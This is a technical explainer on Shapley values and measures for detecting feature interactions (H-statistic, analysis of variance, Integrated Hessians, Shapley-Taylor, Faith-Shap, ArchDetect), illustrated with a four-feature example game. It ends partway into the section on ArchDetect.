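# Detecting feature interactions to choose the terms in Shapley-based explanations

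## Shapley values and the interaction terms behind them

A Shapley-based explanation divides one output of a machine-learning model among its inputs, or features, such as the columns of a medical record, the words of a film review or the patches of an image. Each feature receives a number for its share of the output. The method treats the model as a black box. It hides some of the features, records how the output changes, and repeats this for many selections. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule for dividing the total in 1953, for cooperative games in which players split a joint payoff. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built the rule into SHAP, now one of the most widely used explanation methods in machine learning.

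Features often act together, which a separate score for each feature can't show. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which is praise only because "never" and "fails" cancel each other out. Methods that score words individually give both words a positive score, so the explanation misses the double negative. An explanation can include terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features, but the number of possible groups grows too fast to estimate a term for each one. One solution is to first detect which features interact, then estimate only the terms for those interactions.

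### From a prediction to a game

Let $D$ be the set of $d$ features in a single input. For each subset $S$ of $D$, $\nu(S)$ is the model's output when the features outside $S$ are masked. For a classifier, this output is usually the raw score of the predicted class. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give an example in *ProxySPEX* with the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". If $S$ contains words 1, 2, 5 and 6, the model receives the sentence with "truly" and "elevated" each replaced by a mask symbol. In game theory, the function $\nu$ from subsets to numbers is called the game, or value function, and each subset $S$ is a coalition. There are $2^d$ coalitions, and evaluating each one takes at least one run of the model.

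Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a removed feature must be given some value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods simulate the removal of features and differ in only three choices: how they fill in the removed features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) compares the three ways of filling in features that matter most here. In the formulas, $f$ is the model, $x$ the input under explanation, $b$ a fixed baseline and $X$ a random draw from the data.

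| Game | $\nu(S)$ | What replaces the hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $f(x_S, b_{D\setminus S})$ | The values of one neutral input, such as a blank word |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{D\setminus S})]$ | Values drawn from the data, whatever the shown features are |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Values that occur in the data together with the shown ones |

The choice changes the interactions as well as the single-feature scores. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) includes a toy decision tree that gives patients with both fever and cough a risk of 80 and everyone else a risk of 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Consider a patient with both symptoms. If the baseline is a symptom-free patient, the value is 0 with neither symptom or only one, and 80 with both, so the whole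 80 belongs to the interaction. In the marginal game, the value is 20 with neither symptom, 40 with either one alone, and 80 with both. Each symptom alone now adds 20, which leaves an interaction of 20, a quarter of its size under the symptom-free baseline.

Conditional filling can even produce an interaction where the model has none. Suppose fever adds 40 to the risk and cough adds another 40, with no joint effect, and half the patients in the data have both symptoms while the other half have neither. Knowing whether a patient has a fever then reveals whether they have a cough. For a patient with both, the conditional values are 40 with neither symptom shown, 80 with either one shown, and 80 with both shown, so the second symptom appears to add nothing. The game is non-additive even though the model is a plain sum. Baseline and marginal filling never create interactions from an additive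 model.

Researchers disagree about which game is right. Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional game, saying that only it agrees with the standard axioms of probability. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that some versions of the Shapley value give credit to features the model never uses, and they propose a baseline version instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example of this problem in a linear model whose third feature has a coefficient of zero. The conditional Shapley value of this unused feature is as high as that of the second feature, which the model does use. The paper also warns that an all-zero baseline can mislead, because zero may have no particular meaning for a variable such as height. The conditional game seems awkward for finding which features the model itself combines,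 since it mixes the model's interactions with correlations in the data. A baseline avoids this, but every interaction it yields is relative to the baseline chosen.

### Additive and non-additive effects

A game is additive when the value of every coalition is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each member, regardless of which other features are present. An interaction is any departure from additivity. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define it generally: a function $f$ contains an interaction among the features in a set $I$ if $f$ is not a sum of $|I|$ functions, each of which leaves out a different member of $I$. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which equals $x_1 + x_2$ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and so cannot be split into a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$.

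A game uses only two values of each feature, the actual one and the replacement, so an interaction in the model may not appear in the game. For the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the four possible outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are additive. With baseline (−1, −1), the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 2, which are not.

The discrete derivative measures the departure. For two features $i$ and $j$ it takes the effect of adding both and subtracts the effects of adding each separately:

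$$\Delta_{ij}\nu(T) = \nu(T\cup\{i,j\}) - \nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T\cup\{j\}) + \nu(T).$$

Here $T$ holds the other features that are on show. It fixes the context, meaning the state, shown or masked, of every feature outside the tested pair. For a set $S$ of any size the same idea gives

$$\Delta_S\nu(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,\nu(T\cup L),$$

which is the part of the joint effect that smaller subsets of $S$ do not explain in that context. The number of features in $S$ is the order of the interaction. For a single feature the discrete derivative is just its marginal contribution, $\nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T)$.

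A game with four features will serve as the running example. Let $x_i = 1$ when feature $i$ is on show and 0 when it is masked, and let

$$\nu = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_4 + 3x_1x_2x_3 + 5x_3x_4.$$

The game's value is 0 when every feature is masked and 12 when every feature is shown. Features 3 and 4 have a discrete derivative of 5 in every context. Features 1 and 2 have a discrete derivative of 0 when feature 3 is masked, which makes them look additive, but 3 when feature 3 is shown. They interact under Tsang and colleagues' definition, because every subset of an interacting set also interacts, but a test that masked feature 3 would miss the interaction.

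The discrete derivative of a set in the context where all other features are masked has a name of its own, the Möbius coefficient (game theorists also speak of Harsanyi dividends). Writing it as $a(S)$,

$$a(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T), \qquad \nu(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} a(T).$$

The second equation inverts the first; it gives the value of $S$ as the sum of the coefficients of all subsets of $S$. In the running example, the coefficients are the numbers in front of the products. The coefficient for the pair {3,4} is $\nu(\{3,4\}) - \nu(\{3\}) - \nu(\{4\}) + \nu(\emptyset) = 6 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 5$.

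Fourier coefficients describe the same game in different building blocks. A Möbius term switches on when all of its features are on show. A Fourier term is a parity function, equal to +1 when an even number of its features are on show and to −1 when the number is odd:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S\subseteq D}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,\nu(S), \qquad \nu(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq D}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

Each Fourier coefficient averages over all contexts, while a Möbius coefficient depends on only one. The parity functions are also orthogonal to each other, unlike the Möbius terms. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search for interactions through Möbius coefficients failed in practice because the overlap between Möbius terms amplified noise, so they switched to the Fourier form. Butler and colleagues list exact formulas for converting either set of coefficients into the other. For example,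 the Möbius coefficient of $T$ is $(-2)^{|T|}$ times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of all sets that contain $T$.

A game with few non-zero terms in one form may have many in the other. The running example has five non-zero Möbius coefficients but ten non-zero Fourier coefficients, because a product of three features expands into all eight parity functions on those features.

### The Shapley value and the interaction index

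Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order, and crediting each with the change in the game at the moment it appears. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all orders. In a formula,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)}{\binom{d-1}{|S|}}.$$

The credits in any one order add up to $\nu(D)-\nu(\emptyset)$, so the Shapley values do too. Nothing goes missing and nothing counts twice.

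Feature 3 of the running example shows what happens to an interaction. It has no effect alone. It adds 3 if features 1 and 2 are already there, and 5 if feature 4 is. In a random order it comes after both 1 and 2 one time in three, and after 4 one time in two, so its Shapley value is 3/3 + 5/2 = 3.5. The same reasoning holds for any game. A Möbius term pays out when the last of its features arrives, each of them is equally likely to be last, and so each collects an equal share:

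$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a(T)}{|T|}.$$

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) puts this as an average over all the interaction terms containing the feature, with weights inversely proportional to their order. For the four features it gives

- $\phi_1 = 2 + 3/3 = 3$
- $\phi_2 = 1 + 3/3 = 2$
- $\phi_3 = 3/3 + 5/2 = 3.5$
- $\phi_4 = 1 + 5/2 = 3.5$

and the four sum to 12. Equal sharing also seems to match what people expect. When Lundberg and colleagues showed the fever-and-cough tree to 34 participants and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms, an even split was the most common answer.

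The drawback is that quite different games can have identical Shapley values. The additive game $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 3.5x_3 + 3.5x_4$ has the same Shapley values as the running example, yet showing feature 3 alone is worth 3.5 in the additive game and nothing in the example. Interpreting the Shapley values as the effect of switching a feature on is therefore right for the additive game but badly wrong for the example.

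The Shapley interaction index extends the averaging to sets. It takes the discrete derivative of $S$ and averages it over contexts with Shapley weights:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S\nu(T)}{(d-|S|+1)\binom{d-|S|}{|T|}} = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

For a single feature, the index equals the Shapley value. The pair {1,2} has four contexts, weighted 1/3 when features 3 and 4 are both masked, 1/6 when only one is masked, and 1/3 when neither is. The discrete derivative is 3 in the two contexts that include feature 3 and 0 in the others, so the index is 3/6 + 3/3 = 1.5. The Möbius form gives the same result with less calculation, because the pair's coefficient is 0 and the index adds half of the coefficient of 3 for the triple {1,2,3}. For {3,4}, the derivative is 5 in every context, so the index is also 5.

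| Set | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | −1.375 | 3 |
| {2} | 1 | −0.875 | 2 |
| {3} | 0 | −1.625 | 3.5 |
| {4} | 1 | −1.75 | 3.5 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| {3,4} | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | −0.375 | 3 |

The empty set has a Fourier coefficient of 3.625, which is the average of the game over all coalitions. For every set missing from the table, all values are zero. The single features have negative Fourier coefficients only because a feature's parity function equals −1 when that feature is present.

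Whether features 1 and 2 interact as a pair therefore depends on the column. Their Möbius coefficient is zero, but the values in the other two columns are nonzero because the pair belongs to an interacting triple. Both answers are valid, so a list of "important pairs" means little without the name of the measure behind it. In the conversion formula of Butler and colleagues, only Fourier coefficients of sets with an odd number of features enter the Shapley value. Feature 4's Shapley value of 3.5 comes entirely from its own coefficient, −2 × (−1.75), and the large coefficient of {3,4} does not contribute.

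The convention for SHAP interaction values causes confusion in practice. Lundberg and colleagues split the index of each pair equally between two entries of a matrix, so {3,4} appears as 2.5 in two places. They define a feature's main effect as its Shapley value minus its entries with all the other features. For feature 3 this gives 3.5 − 0.75 − 0.75 − 2.5 = −0.5, even though feature 3 has no effect on its own. This happens because the matrix has no entry for the triple {1,2,3}. Each of its three pairs instead includes half of the triple's effect, which adds up to 1.5 times the true amount, and the main effects have to offset the excess.

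### Why somebody has to choose the terms

With four features anyone can list every term. Larger inputs put an end to that quickly.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 | about $10^{18}$ |
| 101 | 5,050 | 166,650 | about $2.5\times10^{30}$ |

The sizes 60 and 101 come from the test games of Fumagalli and colleagues, who gave their estimators a budget, $m$, of at most 20,000 model queries per explanation. An ordinary regression needs at least as many observations as unknowns. This budget is large enough for a regression with all single features and pairs, but adding all triples raises the number of unknowns above it, to 36,050 for 60 features and 171,801 for 101.

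For text, even the pairwise interactions can be too numerous to estimate. Butler and colleagues explain film reviews of 256 to 512 words, with a query budget that grows with length. For a 256-word review, their largest budget is 16,384 queries, but there are 32,640 pairs of words. Estimating a subset of the terms makes sense only if a small fraction of them accounts for most of the game. Kang and colleagues observe that this is often true for language models, but those terms still have to be found.

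A chosen interaction term can serve two purposes. The first is to make estimates of ordinary Shapley values, one per feature, more accurate, in which case the user never sees the term. In the running example, a regression that includes $x_3x_4$ can attribute the 5 to the pair and then give 2.5 to each feature, while a purely linear fit has to treat the 5 as error. The second is to be the result itself, a score that shows the user that two words, or a word and an image patch, matter together. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate interactions for this second purpose, among other things to show which parts of a caption a vision-language model matches with which parts of a picture.

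Leaving out a helper term makes the Shapley values noisier at a given budget, but a larger budget can fix that. If the omitted term was meant for display, the explanation is missing a finding and the user has no way of noticing.

Tsang and colleagues built ArchDetect to find groups of features worth displaying. It ranks pairs of features by how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. As future work, Fumagalli and colleagues suggest detecting important interactions this way to choose which helper terms to include in PolySHAP, their regression for estimating Shapley values.

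## Measures of interaction strength

A discrete derivative describes a pair of features in one context. With 60 features, each pair has $2^{58}$ contexts, and the derivative can differ in every one. Sorting the pairs requires a single number for each. Researchers in statistics, game theory and neural networks have developed several such measures, which weight the contexts differently and can give the same pair very different scores.

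### The H-statistic and analysis of variance

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, build their measure on partial dependence. The partial dependence $P_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$ is the model's average output when features $j$ and $k$ have the given values and all other features take values from the data. $P_j$ and $P_k$ are the same averages with one feature fixed. After shifting each function to have a mean of zero, $P_{jk}$ equals $P_j + P_k$ if the two features do not interact. The H-statistic measures the discrepancy over the $N$ rows of a dataset:

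$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - P_j(x_{ij}) - P_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}.$$

This is the share of the pair's joint variance that the two separate effects do not explain. It can be computed from only a dataset and the model's outputs, but it requires many model runs. Each value of $P_{jk}$ averages $N$ runs and the sum needs $N$ values, so with 1,000 rows and 60 features, the pairs alone take about 1.8 billion runs. Using a subsample of the data reduces this number, but *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) warns that it makes the statistic unstable. Friedman and Popescu reduce the number of runs by first testing whether each feature interacts with any other, then testing pairs only for the features that do.

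The denominator of $H_{jk}$ is also a problem because it can make unimportant interactions look strong. Friedman and Popescu point out that $H_{jk}$ tests whether an interaction is present, not whether it matters to the model, and they suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model to measure importance. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied the statistic to boosted trees trained on simulated data in which features 1 and 2 interact. The top-ranked pairs were {8,9} and {7,10}, although none of those four features affects the outcome. This probably happened because the trees gave these features a tiny effect by chance, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be large.

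When two features are strongly correlated, a model may also represent a curved effect of one as an interaction between the two. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious because they exist in the model but not in the process that generated the data. To judge how large $H$ has to be, they refit the model to artificial datasets without interactions and compare the resulting values of $H$ with the original. If the aim is to explain the model itself, spurious interactions still matter because the model has learned them.

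Two-way analysis of variance is much older. Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1925, and Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, describe it as the start of a line of detectors that test each combination of features separately. It compares group means. In a game, every feature has two states, so a pair sorts the coalitions into four groups: both features shown, only $j$, only $k$, or neither. The interaction contrast is

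$$\bar\Delta_{jk} = \bar\nu_{11} - \bar\nu_{10} - \bar\nu_{01} + \bar\nu_{00},$$

where each $\bar\nu$ is the mean output of one group. If the groups contain all coalitions, this is the discrete derivative averaged over every context with equal weight, and it equals four times the pair's Fourier coefficient. For $m$ coalitions split evenly among the groups, the test statistic is

$$R_{jk} = \frac{m\,\bar\Delta_{jk}^2/16}{W_{jk}/(m-4)},$$

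where $W_{jk}$ is the sum of squared deviations from the group means.

Both measures can be computed on the 16 coalitions of the running example. The pair {3,4} ranks first on each, with $H^2 = 0.215$ and $R = 5.83$. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} all have a contrast of 1.5, which comes from the same triple, but $H^2$ ranks them {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} and $R$ ranks them in reverse. The orders differ because the H-statistic divides by the variance the pair explains, so strong separate effects lower the score, while analysis of variance divides by the variance the pair leaves unexplained, so the same effects raise its score.

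At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect the interaction in {3,4} but miss those in the other three pairs. The outputs are exact, so $W$ contains only the effects of the other features and no random error. Analysis of variance can therefore rank pairs in a game, but its significance levels lose their usual meaning. Even with noisy data, testing every pair is risky, as Tsang, Enouen and Liu warn. If no features interacted, testing 1,770 pairs at the 5% level would still flag about 88 of them.

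### Squaring before averaging

Both statistics average over contexts first and square afterwards, so a pair whose effect changes sign can cancel itself out. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, discuss a game where this happens. Three features vote, and the output is 1 if at least two are on show and 0 otherwise. For features 1 and 2,

- with feature 3 masked, the discrete derivative is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$;
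- with feature 3 shown, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally, so it is zero for this pair and, by symmetry, for the other two. The analysis-of-variance contrast and the H-statistic are also zero, even though the H-statistic contains a square. A detector using any of these measures would detect no interaction between any two features in a majority vote. Squaring the derivative in each context before averaging gives 1.

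This measure is the mean squared difference. For a set $S$ it is

$$Q(S) = \frac{1}{2^{d-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus S}\left(\Delta_S\nu(T)\right)^2 = 4^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)^2.$$

In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) prove the second equality, up to scaling. They write the game as a sum of parity functions. Taking the discrete derivative removes every term that doesn't involve all of $S$ and multiplies the others by $2^{|S|}$ or its negative. Parity functions are orthogonal, so averaging the squared derivative eliminates the cross terms.

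$Q$ is therefore zero only if neither $S$ nor any larger set containing it has a nonzero Fourier coefficient. In the running example, $Q$ is 25 for {3,4} and 4.5 for {1,2}. The 4.5 consists of the squared average, $1.5^2 = 2.25$, and another 2.25 for the variation between contexts, which analysis of variance would leave out. $Q$ discards the sign of the interaction, so it does not show whether two words reinforce each other or make each other redundant.

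For continuous features, the corresponding measure is the mean square of the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_j\partial x_k$, which Friedman and Popescu use to define an interaction. Enouen and Liu prefer finite differences in their experiments because they can be computed from a black box's outputs alone.

### Integrated Hessians and the problem with ReLU

With access to a network's gradients, it is possible to compute scores for all pairs together. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend Integrated Gradients, a method that scores single features by adding up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. The resulting score for feature $i$ is itself a function of the input. Applying Integrated Gradients again, to this function, shows how much feature $j$ contributes to the score of feature $i$. For two different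 features the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f\left(b+st(x-b)\right)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt.$$

Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Integrating along a path matters because the second derivative at the input alone can be zero even when features interact. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The network's output was flat around all four data points, so its Hessian there was zero. Integrated Hessians still detected the negative interaction between the features.

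All entries of the matrix, including the diagonal terms $\Gamma_{ii}$, add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of feature $i$, but this interpretation can be misleading. Suppose the running example's polynomial also defines the model for values between 0 and 1. A product of $n$ features then contributes its coefficient divided by $n^2$ to each matrix entry involving only those features, so {3,4} receives 5/4 = 1.25 and {1,2} receives 3/9 = 0.33. Feature 3 has a diagonal term of 1.58, although it has no effect on its own.

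Integrated Hessians fail on networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero inside each piece and undefined on the boundaries between pieces. These boundaries have no volume, so a computer evaluating the integral at sample points will almost always miss them and report zero for every pair of features. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with baseline (−1, −1) and input (1, 1) has a discrete derivative of 2, but sampled Integrated Hessians return 0 because all of the interaction lies on the line $x_1+x_2=0$.

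Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, without retraining the network:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

This turns each crease into a narrow bend of width about $1/\beta$, where the second derivative is positive. In the two-feature example, the score approaches 0.35 as $\beta$ grows. A large $\beta$ stays close to the original network, but the narrower bends mean the integral needs more sample points. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points that grows with $\beta^2$. A small $\beta$ needs fewer points, but the scores are then for a noticeably different function.

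Later methods smooth the network differently. *SmoothHess* (2023) convolves the whole network with a Gaussian, which averages its output over small random shifts of the input. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, replaces SoftPlus with a square-root approximation that gave less noisy explanations. Discrete derivatives need no smoothing, because switching a feature from masked to shown is a large enough step to cross the creases.

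The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 sample points for most problems, and about 50 were often enough. They compared this with approximating the Shapley interaction index from 200 random samples. For 1,000 predictions with 500 features, they estimated that computing the index would take about 1,000 hours, and they did not finish the run.

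### The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices

The scores from the Shapley interaction index don't add up to the prediction, which is a drawback when showing them to a user. The Shapley values alone already account for the whole change in output, and the pair scores are in addition to that total. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a game that is a single product of $n$ features. Its total value is 1, but its pair scores sum to $n/2$.

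Their Shapley-Taylor index fixes the sum. The user chooses a maximum order $k$, and the index is

$$I^{\mathrm{ST}}(S)=\begin{cases}\Delta_S\nu(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S|<k,\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{d}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S\nu(T)}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}} & \text{if } |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

Sets smaller than the maximum order $k$ keep their Möbius coefficients, and sets of size $k$ absorb all the larger interactions. With $k=2$, the running example gives single-feature scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1, a score of 5 for {3,4}, and 1 for each pair in the triple. These sum to 12, as they should.

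Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this scheme pushes too much into the highest order and judges single features only by what they do alone. They define their index as the best approximation of the game by terms up to order $k$. The scores $E(T)$ minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Big(\nu(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le k}E(T)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

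subject to matching the game exactly when all features are masked and when all are shown. With $k=1$ this yields the ordinary Shapley values. With $k=2$ in the running example, the pairs score 5 for {3,4} and 1.5 for the other three. The single features score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the total is again 12. The triple is worth 3, but its three pairs together receive 4.5, so the score of each of its features drops by 0.5 to offset the excess. Feature 3 has no effect of its own and therefore ends up negative.

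The pair scores of all three indices are averages of the same quantity. Show each of the other features independently with probability $t$, and let $\bar\Delta_{ij}(t)$ be the expected discrete derivative of the pair. Each index is the integral of $w(t)\,\bar\Delta_{ij}(t)$ from 0 to 1, with its own weight:

| Index for pairs, with $k=2$ | Weight $w(t)$ | Contexts it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | $1$ | None, all sizes count equally |
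| Shapley-Taylor | $2(1-t)$ | Those with few features shown |
| Faith-Shap | $6t(1-t)$ | Those with about half the features shown |

This explains their results for the majority vote, where $\bar\Delta_{12}(t) = 1-2t$. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap have symmetric weights, so the positive and negative halves cancel and both indices give zero. Shapley-Taylor puts more weight on the positive half and gives 1/3. In other games the three indices disagree even about the sign of a pair's interaction, so the choice of index matters when the scores are reported.

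All three need only the model's outputs, but computing them exactly takes all $2^d$ coalitions. Tsai and colleagues measured how many model evaluations it takes to estimate the pair scores to within a mean squared error of 0.001:

| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing data, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

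Part of the gap probably comes from the different estimators. Tsai and colleagues fitted Faith-Shap with a regression that favours sparse solutions, but estimated the other two by sampling random feature orders.

### Where the measures agree

On the running example, all seven measures make the same coarse distinctions.

| Pair | $H^2$ | $R$ (analysis of variance) | $Q$ (mean squared difference) | Integrated Hessians | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
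|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3,4} | 0.215 | 5.83 | 25 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {1,2} | 0.050 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| {2,3} | 0.040 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| {1,3} | 0.030 | 0.29 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| {1,4}, {2,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every measure ranks the pair {3,4} first and the two pairs that don't interact last. Only the H-statistic and analysis of variance separate the three middle pairs, and they do so because of their denominators. This agreement depends on the game, in which no pair effect changes sign. The measures differ in three ways that matter for games without this property.

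| Measure | Usual scope | Sign | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | Dataset | Squared after averaging | Average over the data |
| Analysis of variance | Dataset | Squared after averaging | All, equally weighted |
| Mean squared difference | Either | Squared before averaging | All, or a sample |
| Integrated Hessians | One prediction | Signed | Points between baseline and input |
| Shapley interaction index | One prediction | Signed | All, with Shapley weights |
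| Shapley-Taylor | One prediction | Signed | All at order $k$, only the empty one below it |
| Faith-Shap | One prediction | Signed | All, through the regression |

A measure that ranks interactions well over a whole dataset can rank them poorly for individual predictions. Janizek and colleagues trained networks with smooth units on five random features to predict a weighted sum of all ten products of two features. They then compared each measure's ranking of the pairs with the true one. Averaged over the dataset, the size of the plain Hessian gave a ranking with a correlation of 1.000. For individual predictions, its correlation was 0.008, compared with 0.991 for Integrated Hessians and 0.992 for the Shapley interaction index. A term such as $10x_1x_2$ has a second derivative of 10 everywhere, but its contribution to a prediction depends on the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

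When minimums and maximums replaced the products, the dataset-level correlations of all three measures stayed at 1.000. For individual predictions, the correlation fell to 0.313 for Integrated Hessians and 0.271 for the Shapley interaction index. A measure can therefore rank interactions correctly for the dataset but poorly for an individual prediction. A Shapley-based explanation concerns a single prediction, so it needs a local measure, although a global ranking can be reused for many predictions.

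Evaluating only a few contexts takes fewer queries but can miss an interaction. In the running example, a measure would miss the pair {1,2} if it always masked feature 3 and would overstate the pair's average effect if it always showed feature 3.

These measures give each pair of features a single symmetric score, so they don't show which feature dominates. *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) instead computes the Shapley value of one feature using only the coalitions that contain the other. In "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", "surprisingly" loses its influence when "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present.

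### What detection and reporting require

A score shown to the user needs a sign to distinguish words that cancel each other, such as "not" and "good", from two words of praise that reinforce each other. It should also be part of a total that the user can check. In the running example, the prediction is 12 above the baseline, but the Shapley interaction index gives a total of 12 for the single features and another 9.5 for the pairs. The Shapley-Taylor scores sum to 12, as do the Faith-Shap scores.

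A detector only has to rank the pairs correctly, so its scores don't need to preserve the scale or sign of the interactions. However, if positive and negative effects cancel in the average, a pair can score zero and never reach the next stage, so it is better to square the effects before averaging them.

The number of model queries limits how many contexts a detector can use. Starting from one coalition, a detector can switch each feature, and then each pair of features, between shown and masked. For 60 features this takes 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 queries and gives every pair's discrete derivative in one context. A budget of 20,000 queries is enough for ten contexts, compared with the two that ArchDetect uses, but leaves little for estimating the Shapley values afterwards.

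## ArchDetect: scoring every pair of features in two contexts

For each pair of features, ArchDetect estimates the mean squared difference from two contexts instead of all $2^{d-2}$. The features outside the pair all have their actual values in one context and their baseline values in the other. ArchDetect needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Tsang and colleagues designed it as the detection half of the Archipelago framework. The other half, ArchAttribute, scores the groups of features that ArchDetect finds.

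### Eight model outputs for one pair

Tsang and colleagues use the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" as an example. To test "bad" and "awful", ArchDetect keeps the other words and runs the model on four versions of the sentence: with both words, without "bad", without "awful", and without either. It replaces each removed word with a blank token. It then repeats the four runs with all the other words blanked.

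Let $x$ be the input, $b$ the baseline, and $z$ the values of all features other than $i$ and $j$. The interaction strength in the context $z$ is

$$\omega_{ij}(z)=\left(\frac{f(x_i,x_j,z)-f(b_i,x_j,z)-f(x_i,b_j,z)+f(b_i,b_j,z)}{h_i\,h_j}\right)^2,$$

where $h_i=|x_i-b_i|$ is the size of the step from the baseline to the actual value. ArchDetect's score is the average of $\omega_{ij}$ over the two contexts.

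The formula comes from calculus, where the fraction approximates the mixed partial derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ for small steps. For large steps, the fraction is zero only when a flat plane can pass through all four outputs. Each feature takes only two values here, so the outputs of any additive function of the two features lie on a plane, and a non-zero fraction means that the features interact.

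Dividing by the step sizes can change the ranking. Suppose two pairs each have a discrete derivative of 4. Both score 16 if all the steps are 1, but if one feature is an age that moves from 30 to 40, its pair scores 0.16, although the effect on the output is the same. Shapley values measure changes in output, so unit steps suit them better. Tsang and colleagues set $h_i=h_j=1$ for text and images.

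With unit steps, the score depends only on the game:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\left(\Delta_{ij}\nu(\emptyset)\right)^2+\left(\Delta_{ij}\nu(D\setminus\{i,j\})\right)^2}{2}.$$

For features 1 and 2 of the running example, the four values with features 3 and 4 masked are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the discrete derivative is $3-2-1+0=0$. With features 3 and 4 unmasked, it is $12-8-7+6=3$. The score is therefore $(0+9)/2=4.5$.

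| Pair | Derivative, others masked | Derivative, others on show | ArchDetect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3,4} | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
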